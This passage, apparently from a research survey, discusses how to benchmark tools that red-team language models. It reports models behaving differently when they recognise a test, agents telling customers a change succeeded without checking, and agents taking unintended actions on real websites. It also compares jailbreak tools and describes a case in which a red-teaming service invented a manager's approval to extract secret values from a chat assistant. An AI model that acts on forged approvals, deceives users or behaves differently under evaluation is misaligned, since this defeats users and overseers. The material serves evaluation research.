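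The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers altered models' internal awareness of being tested. This changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. In another experiment, adding or removing remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In a third, such remarks had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models.

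Evaluators already face this uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

If recognising tests made models lower every red-teaming tool's success rate by the same proportion, the rates would be misleading but the ranking of tools would stay the same. The ranking could change if one tool writes natural conversations and another writes prompts that are obviously tests. Researchers could check for this by measuring how easily a model recognises each tool's transcripts as tests, as Li and colleagues do for existing benchmarks.

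### Agents that shape their own test

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by looking up a booking and changing it. Its actions determine what information it sees next, so two runs can start identically and end up testing different things. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SSCBench*, using 1,191 runs of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. They planted a false piece of information in each run and recorded whether the agent relied on it.

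In one type of case, a customer asks for a flight change, and the booking system reports success without changing anything. An agent that looks up the booking again before replying will see that the change failed. Another agent may tell the customer the change is done before checking, or may never check. The table shows when each model saw the contradicting evidence in its first run of each case.

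| Model | Before relying on the report or correcting it | Afterwards | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Agents accepted the false report in 101 of these 141 runs, but they had seen contrary evidence in time in only 17 of the 101. They saw it too late in 27 and never saw it in 57, so the high acceptance rate doesn't mean that agents usually ignore such evidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted the report every time, but it never looked for evidence, so we can't tell from its runs how it would have responded to any.

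The test conditions also varied between repeated runs of the same case with the same model. This happened in 11 of the 89 groups of comparable runs for the three models that the team ran repeatedly. When the team removed wording that cued a second lookup of the booking, the number of runs in which the evidence arrived in time fell from 54 of 115 to none.

The benchmark uses two safeguards similar to Magma's. The team accepted a case only after recording a way for an agent to find the evidence in time, much as a triggering input proves that a bug is possible. They also recorded when the evidence appeared in each run, which serves a purpose similar to a canary's. General-purpose tools for analysing agent transcripts were a poor substitute for these records. The most accurate one found the exact step at which an agent first relied on the false information in only 51% of cases.

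Agents can also affect things outside the test. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and the company suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Simulated websites prevent such accidents and make runs easier to repeat, but a model may more easily recognise them as tests.

### An open model as a fixed target

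Many of these problems disappear if researchers use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. They can archive the weights, the software and the simulated environment, and the developer cannot withdraw the archived copy or train it to resist later attacks. A group that develops a new tool three years later can run it on the same target.

Besides archiving the weights, researchers need to record the type of processor and the numerical precision. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran open models under 12 combinations of hardware and settings, and found that their accuracy could vary even when they always picked the most likely word. Software that makes calculations independent of batch size reduced Thinking Machines Lab's 80 different replies to one, but according to *GYROval*, such software slows processing by about a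 third.

Researchers also have to keep their own copy of the model. Maple and colleagues planned to test ten open models through a hosting company but lost two when the company changed what it offered. Another was a compressed version of the published model and may not behave identically to it.

A fixed, open model is almost as good a target for comparing tools as an old version of libpng. It still has no list of distinct flaws, and it may still recognise that it is being tested. But every tool can be run on the same model, and researchers can examine its internal activity to study whether that recognition affects the results.

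The disadvantage is that the strongest deployed systems are mostly hosted and often have defences that a downloaded model lacks. None of the 1,500 attacks that Timm and colleagues tried was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They left out tools that adapt to the target's replies, which might have done better. Still, many simple tools would tie at zero on these models by that measure, just as fuzzers tie on a program where none finds a bug. Researchers may need weaker targets to see any difference between tools, but that difference may not matter on a strong target.

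### Do rankings carry over to hosted models?

Tool rankings can change a great deal even from one open model to another. This table splits Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of eight tools by its three target models. It shows four tools' success rates, as scored by the language-model judge, and their resulting ranks among the eight.

| Tool | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 30% (1st) | 32% (7th) | 50% (1st) |
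| PAP | 22% (2nd) | 100% (1st) | 36% (3rd) |
| GCG | 18% (3rd) | 34% (joint 5th) | 28% (4th) |
| AutoDAN | 0% (joint last) | 64% (joint 2nd) | 46% (2nd) |

Across all eight tools, the rank correlation between pairs of models averages only about 0.16, but about 0.67 under the judge that looks for refusal phrases. The higher correlation doesn't make the refusal-phrase ranking more trustworthy, because that judge counted mere translations of a request as successes. The tools also had unequal budgets, so the low correlation is a reason for caution rather than a precise estimate.

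Rankings differ among hosted models too. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the most successful type of attack varied among the Claude models it tested. A single persuasive prompt succeeded in 7.63% of attempts on Fable 5.1, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5. On Fable 5.1, its success rate was within a percentage point of that of a much more elaborate search.

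One reason to expect such changes is that some attacks only work on a capable model. Maple and colleagues give the example of an encoded request, which a weak model may fail to understand and so answer harmlessly. A stronger model can decode it, and will comply unless its safety training covers encoded requests of that kind. A tool that relies on encoding could therefore rank low on a small open model and higher on a large hosted one. It could fall again once developers train against it.

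Choosing an open model that resembles the hosted one might help. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that, among 20 open models, attacks carried over better between models with similar internal activity. But outsiders can't measure that similarity for a hosted model, and the study tested whether individual attacks carry over, not whether rankings of tools do.

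Large differences between tools seem more likely to persist across models. In Timm and colleagues' tests, the expert's attacks succeeded more often on average than the random ones on every hosted model. But that study targeted no open models, and Nguyen and colleagues targeted no hosted ones. A direct test would run the same tools, with equal budgets and the same checked judge, on several models of each kind. If tool rankings agreed as well between open and hosted models as among hosted models, open models would be adequate substitutes for comparing tools.

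## How could a shared collection for AI testing tools be built?

No existing collection provides everything needed to run several tools on the same models with equal budgets and a judge whose verdicts have been checked. But most of the parts already exist in either AI testing or software testing.

### Existing collections

Red-teaming papers used to be about as hard to compare as early fuzzing papers. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work. Even the permitted length of a reply could change a tool's attack success rate by up to 30%. *HarmBench*, their paper, fixed the length at 512 tokens (word fragments) and supplied 510 harmful goals, an open judge model and results for 18 attack methods on 33 models.

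HarmBench sets aside 100 goals for development and forbids tuning on the other 410. But all 510 are public, so the rule depends on trust, and AI companies can also train their models on the test goals. HarmBench does not fix the number of queries each tool makes while searching. The target model answers each finished prompt at temperature zero, which hides harmful replies that appear only some of the time.

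Mazeika and colleagues took more care over the judge. They tested candidate judges on refusals that turn into compliance, random harmless paragraphs and harmful answers to a different request, and many judges from earlier papers did badly. Their own judge counts a clear attempt as a success, even if the model writes malicious code that doesn't work, because they wanted to measure willingness separately from ability. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) counts factually wrong replies as failures, so its results conflict with the success labels in several published data sets. This doesn't prove those labels wrong, because the definitions of success differ. A new collection could record both willingness and accuracy.

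Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues published JailbreakBench in 2024, with 100 harmful requests and a public archive of attack prompts. Researchers now use HarmBench and JailbreakBench to test judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) uses 596 replies from HarmBench, each labelled by three people. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) uses 400 labelled replies to questions drawn partly from JailbreakBench.

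Mistakes in shared data affect every study that uses it. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a detector of alignment failures, reports four apparent false alarms on JailbreakBench's harmless requests. Three were explicit refusals that the data wrongly labelled "no refusal". *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that HarmBench's goals come from the policies of four AI companies, so the goals can conflict with another evaluator's rules, especially on borderline questions about weapons or computer security.

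*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the draft that preceded Maple and colleagues' MLCommons benchmark. The draft sends 1,200 requests to a model, first as written and then disguised by various attacks, and measures how much less safe the replies become. MLCommons reports that all 39 models did worse under attack than without it. The benchmark compares models rather than tools, and the published results don't identify the models or the attacks.

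The draft's judge missed 17.1% of unsafe replies and flagged 29.7% of acceptable ones, so a model that never gave an unsafe reply would seem to do so almost 30% of the time. Another candidate judge missed only 11.4% of unsafe replies but flagged 75.9% of acceptable ones. Goel and colleagues grade each model relative to a reference model, which cancels the judge's errors only if the judge is equally unreliable on both. MLCommons (2026) has since recommended checking judges separately on each family of attacks, because a judge can do well on average and still handle one family badly.

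*Inspect AI* (2024), from the UK AI Security Institute, is a framework for running evaluations, so its users choose the targets, goals, judge and budget themselves. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a similar framework with 37 attack methods built in. In the paper's tests on 20 models, one method succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5% of the time and another 90.5%. A collection with only a few tools could therefore make the same model look safe or highly vulnerable, depending on which tools it included.

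For FAR.AI's leaderboard of hosted models, Timm and colleagues used 360 goals and checked their judge against 600 replies labelled by people. The judge flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. They reported both error rates for individual models too.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to compare the red-teaming tools themselves. It adapts ten open-source applications in which AI agents handle tasks such as email, banking and coding, and adds 46 scenarios, each with a specific forbidden outcome. Four red-teaming services can connect to the applications. A program checks the application's records to decide whether an attack succeeded.

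In one scenario, an ordinary member of a company's group chat has five messages to extract a management-only memo about a merger. The member can't open the memo, but the chat's assistant can reach it through another agent. The assistant at first refused Promptfoo, one of the four services. Promptfoo then invented an approval from the project lead and told the assistant to ask the other agent directly. The assistant accepted the approval without checking, and Promptfoo found all three secret values. In another scenario, Promptfoo used ten messages and failed to get a coding agent to reveal a secret key. Zhou and colleagues have reported only these two runs, so there is no ranking of tools yet.

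| Collection | Targets | Goals | Judge | Budget and repetition | Versions and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues | 24 open and 9 closed models | 510 | Open classifier; hash check for copyright | Fixed reply length; one reply per prompt | Public code and goals |
| JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues | Open and hosted models | 100 | Language model | Each tool's own settings | Public archive of prompts |
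| MLCommons draft, by Goel and colleagues | Unnamed open models | 1,200 | Language model | One prompt per attack type and request | Numbered versions |
| OpenRT, by Wang and colleagues | 20 models; users can add others | Replaceable | Replaceable | Set by the user | Promise of long-term maintenance |
| FAR.AI leaderboard, by Timm and colleagues | 7 hosted models | 360 | Three scores from one language model | Same 1,500 attacks; weak ones dropped early | Updates as new models appear |
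| GreyZone, by Zhou and colleagues | 10 agent applications | 46 | Programs that check records | Message limit per scenario; two runs so far | Public code and leaderboard |

### A possible design

The organizers of a new collection could hold a yearly competition, like SV-COMP. In the main track, every tool would run against the same archived open-weight models.

Hosted models need a separate track with dated results. Timm and colleagues, for example, reported the two weeks in which they ran their tests. To compare tools, organisers would also have to alternate between them, and they shouldn't merge the results with those from a later round.

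A third track would use models with planted behaviours or hidden abilities, and similar models with nothing planted as controls. AuditBench has no such controls and doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so a tool could raise its score by listing common faults. The false alarms in the auditing games show why controls are needed. The builders should also check that every planted behaviour can be triggered, and plant behaviours in several ways, as AuditBench does.

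Developers would get one set of goals to practise on, and the organisers would keep another set hidden for the final run. Sending hidden goals to a hosted model reveals them to the company that runs it, so the hosted track would need its own goals, replaced after every round.

Every tool would get the same number of replies from the target and use the same attacker model. The organisers would separately report each tool's other model calls and computing time. They would also enter a baseline that only repeats the original request. Repetition is useless at temperature zero, so the targets should run at their normal settings.

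People would label a sample of replies for every pairing of tool and target to measure the judge's errors. A program could check some goals without a judge. In GreyZone, for example, it can look for a secret value somewhere it shouldn't be. This check resembles one of Magma's canaries and is just as narrow, so it would miss an agent that paraphrased the secret.

The remaining elements come from SV-COMP. After a practice period, the organisers would freeze the tools, targets, goals and judge. Teams could then challenge a goal that isn't harmful or a verdict that looks wrong, and a jury could void the case. This might have caught the mislabelled refusals in JailbreakBench. But teams can only challenge cases they can see, so the organisers would have to reveal the hidden goals before settling the scores, and could use each hidden set for only one round.

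A finding would count only if others could replay it. The tool would submit the whole conversation and the model's settings, and the organisers would rerun the conversation perhaps 20 times and report how often the attack worked. Zhou and colleagues also restore an application's data between runs, because one attack can change the data the next one runs on.

SV-COMP's penalties would need the most adjustment. Suppose a red-teaming tool earned 1 point for each accepted finding and, at SV-COMP's ratio, lost 16 for each rejected one. If the judge missed 23.6% of real successes, as FAR.AI's did, a tool that reported nothing but real successes would average

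0.764 × 1 − 0.236 × 16 ≈ −3.0 points per finding.

With a penalty of one point, it would average about +0.5. The organisers could keep the penalty small, or apply it only after people confirm that a finding is false.

| Element | Source | Evidence from AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen open-weight targets | Magma's fixed programs | In use, but copies of a model can differ |
| Dated track for hosted models | FAR.AI leaderboard | Tried for comparing models, not tools |
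| Planted behaviours | Magma, AuditBench | In use; realism uncertain |
| Unaltered control models | Auditing games | Tried with one team of human testers |
| Development and hidden goals | HarmBench, MLCommons | In use; HarmBench's test goals are public |
| Equal budgets | *Fair ASR*, fuzzing studies | Tried |
| Repeated requests as a baseline | Chouldechova and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues | Tried on small open models |
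| Judge accuracy per target and tool | Chouldechova and colleagues | FAR.AI reports it per target |
| Program that checks for success | GreyZone, Magma | Two trial runs in GreyZone |
| Freeze date | SV-COMP | Inference from software; untested |
| Challenges to bad cases | SV-COMP | Inference from software; untested |
| Penalties for false findings | SV-COMP | Inference from software; untested |
| Findings that others can replay | SV-COMP's witnesses | Replays tried; untested as a scoring rule |

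"Untested" here means that none of the collections above has tried the element. The combination is also untested, and some parts could interfere with each other, as hidden goals and challenges do.

### What a round would cost

Suppose the main track runs four tools, including the repeated-request baseline, on 12 models with 50 goals. Each tool gets ten trials per goal on each model, with up to 100 queries per trial. The total is 4 × 12 × 50 × 10 = 24,000 trials and up to 2.4 million queries. At HarmBench's limit of 512 tokens per reply, the models would write up to about 1.2 billion tokens. A judge would have to read every reply, and giving each one three scores, as on FAR.AI's leaderboard, would take up to 7.2 million judge calls.

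Each of these cuts would save money but weaken a particular conclusion:

| Cut | Trials | Queries | Claim that becomes hard to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trials instead of 10 | 7,200 | 720,000 | A tool's lead on one model is not due to chance |
| 4 models instead of 12 | 8,000 | 800,000 | The ranking carries over to other models |
| 10 goals instead of 50 | 4,800 | 480,000 | The result holds for a wide range of requests |
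| 20 queries instead of 100 | 24,000 | 480,000 | One tool is better in a long search |
| No repeated-request baseline | 18,000 | 1,800,000 | A tool does better than asking again |

As with fuzzers, three trials are too few for a Mann–Whitney test. Cutting goals instead makes a tool's measured success rate less precise. If a tool always succeeds on half of the possible goals and never on the rest, its measured rate on 50 randomly chosen goals has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, however many trials it gets. With ten goals, the margin is about 31 points. For a general ranking, 100 goals with five trials each would therefore be better than 50 goals with ten, since both take 500 trials in total.

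The baseline's repeated requests don't depend on earlier replies, so the organisers could collect 200 replies per goal from each model and calculate how often a random 100 of them would include a success. This would cut the baseline from 600,000 queries to 120,000, and only the estimates for very rare successes would become much less accurate.

Recording when each success occurs gives results for every smaller query budget from the same run, but a tool that adjusts its search to its budget might have searched differently with fewer queries. Stopping each trial at its first success would also save queries, but the judge could mistake a failure for a success and end the search too early.

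Timm and colleagues saved more by screening. They tried each of their 1,500 attacks on eight goals per area and kept those that worked on at least half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 more goals, then tried those that passed again on all 72. The first stage took 240,000 attempts on four models, while testing every attack on the full set would have taken 2.16 million. An attack that works on 75% of goals has a 97% chance of passing the first stage. Screening is a good way to find strong attacks, but it gives only rough success rates for weak ones, so it is less useful for ranking tools.

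Besides queries, the round requires processor time to generate prompts. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG, which searches for a suffix that overcomes a model's refusals, needs 20 minutes on a powerful graphics processor to produce one prompt for a small model. At that rate, GCG's 6,000 trials in the round would take 2,000 processor hours.

Checking the judge would take many hours of human work. Four tools and 12 models make 48 pairings, so 100 labels for each would mean 4,800 labels, eight times as many as in FAR.AI's check. But with too few labels, the organisers couldn't rule out that the judge favours one tool. In FAR.AI's initial count of biology replies, the judge made no false alarms on 19 failed attacks, but its true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 16.8%.

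Three hosted models would add up to 600,000 queries, and the organisers would have to pay for them again in every round.

### Openness and misuse

Magma's maintainers can publish an input that triggers an old libpng bug because developers have already fixed the bug in current versions. A prompt that gets past an open-weight model's safeguards is more dangerous to publish, since nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded, and the prompt may work on other models too.

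The existing collections handle this risk differently. Wang and colleagues released the code for all 37 of OpenRT's attack methods. Mazeika and colleagues published their goals and code but removed potentially harmful details from the background texts. FAR.AI redacted its public report and gave the full version to the affected companies before publication. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers can request the full version. MLCommons does not disclose its attack prompts.

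A published list of successful prompts would give beginners some of an experienced tester's knowledge of which techniques to combine. One argument for publishing everything is that attackers can already find the techniques themselves. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says a person could find some of the ones it used online in about fifteen minutes. But in the same project, only about 6% of random combinations were universal attacks on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% (385 of 500) of those that an experienced tester put together from the same techniques.

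Gated access makes mistakes harder to find because fewer people can look for them. NEUZZ's developers could show what was wrong with the MLFuzz study only because they could read its code. The gatekeeper also decides who counts as an established researcher, and companies with access can train their models against the attacks, which would spoil later comparisons.

A collection could publish the targets, development goals, budgets, verdicts and human labels, and restrict access to the successful prompts and harmful replies. It could also publish a hash of each restricted file so that approved reviewers could confirm that nobody had altered it. Goel and colleagues recommend including a register of hashes in the records kept for auditors. Outsiders could check the arithmetic and the statistics, but they would have to trust the reviewers about the replies.

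Harmless goals would reduce the conflict further. If the secret is an invented merger memo, the organisers can publish the reply that reveals it. The prompt that produced the reply might still work on a real company's assistant, so they would have to decide separately whether to publish prompts.

### Paying for upkeep

A shared collection needs people to settle challenges, label replies, replace goals and add new models every year. Magma has relied heavily on students and interns for such work, and FuzzBench's free service depended on Google. A one-off research grant could pay for building a collection but not for maintaining it afterwards.

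An industry consortium can draw on its members' money and staff, as MLCommons does. Employees of Google, Amazon and Nvidia helped write its draft benchmark, and some of these companies sell models that such a benchmark might test. Public money avoids that conflict. Singapore's National Research Foundation paid for GreyZone, and Zhou and colleagues accepted no company funding for it. Red-teaming services could also pay entry fees, since a good result would help them find customers, but they shouldn't choose the goals or the judge.

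A public grant could pay for permanent staff, and companies could donate computing time to run the open-weight models. Free access to hosted models would be less useful, because the company would know which account belonged to the testers and could treat its requests differently. The organisers should buy that access as ordinary customers, if the terms of service allow such testing.
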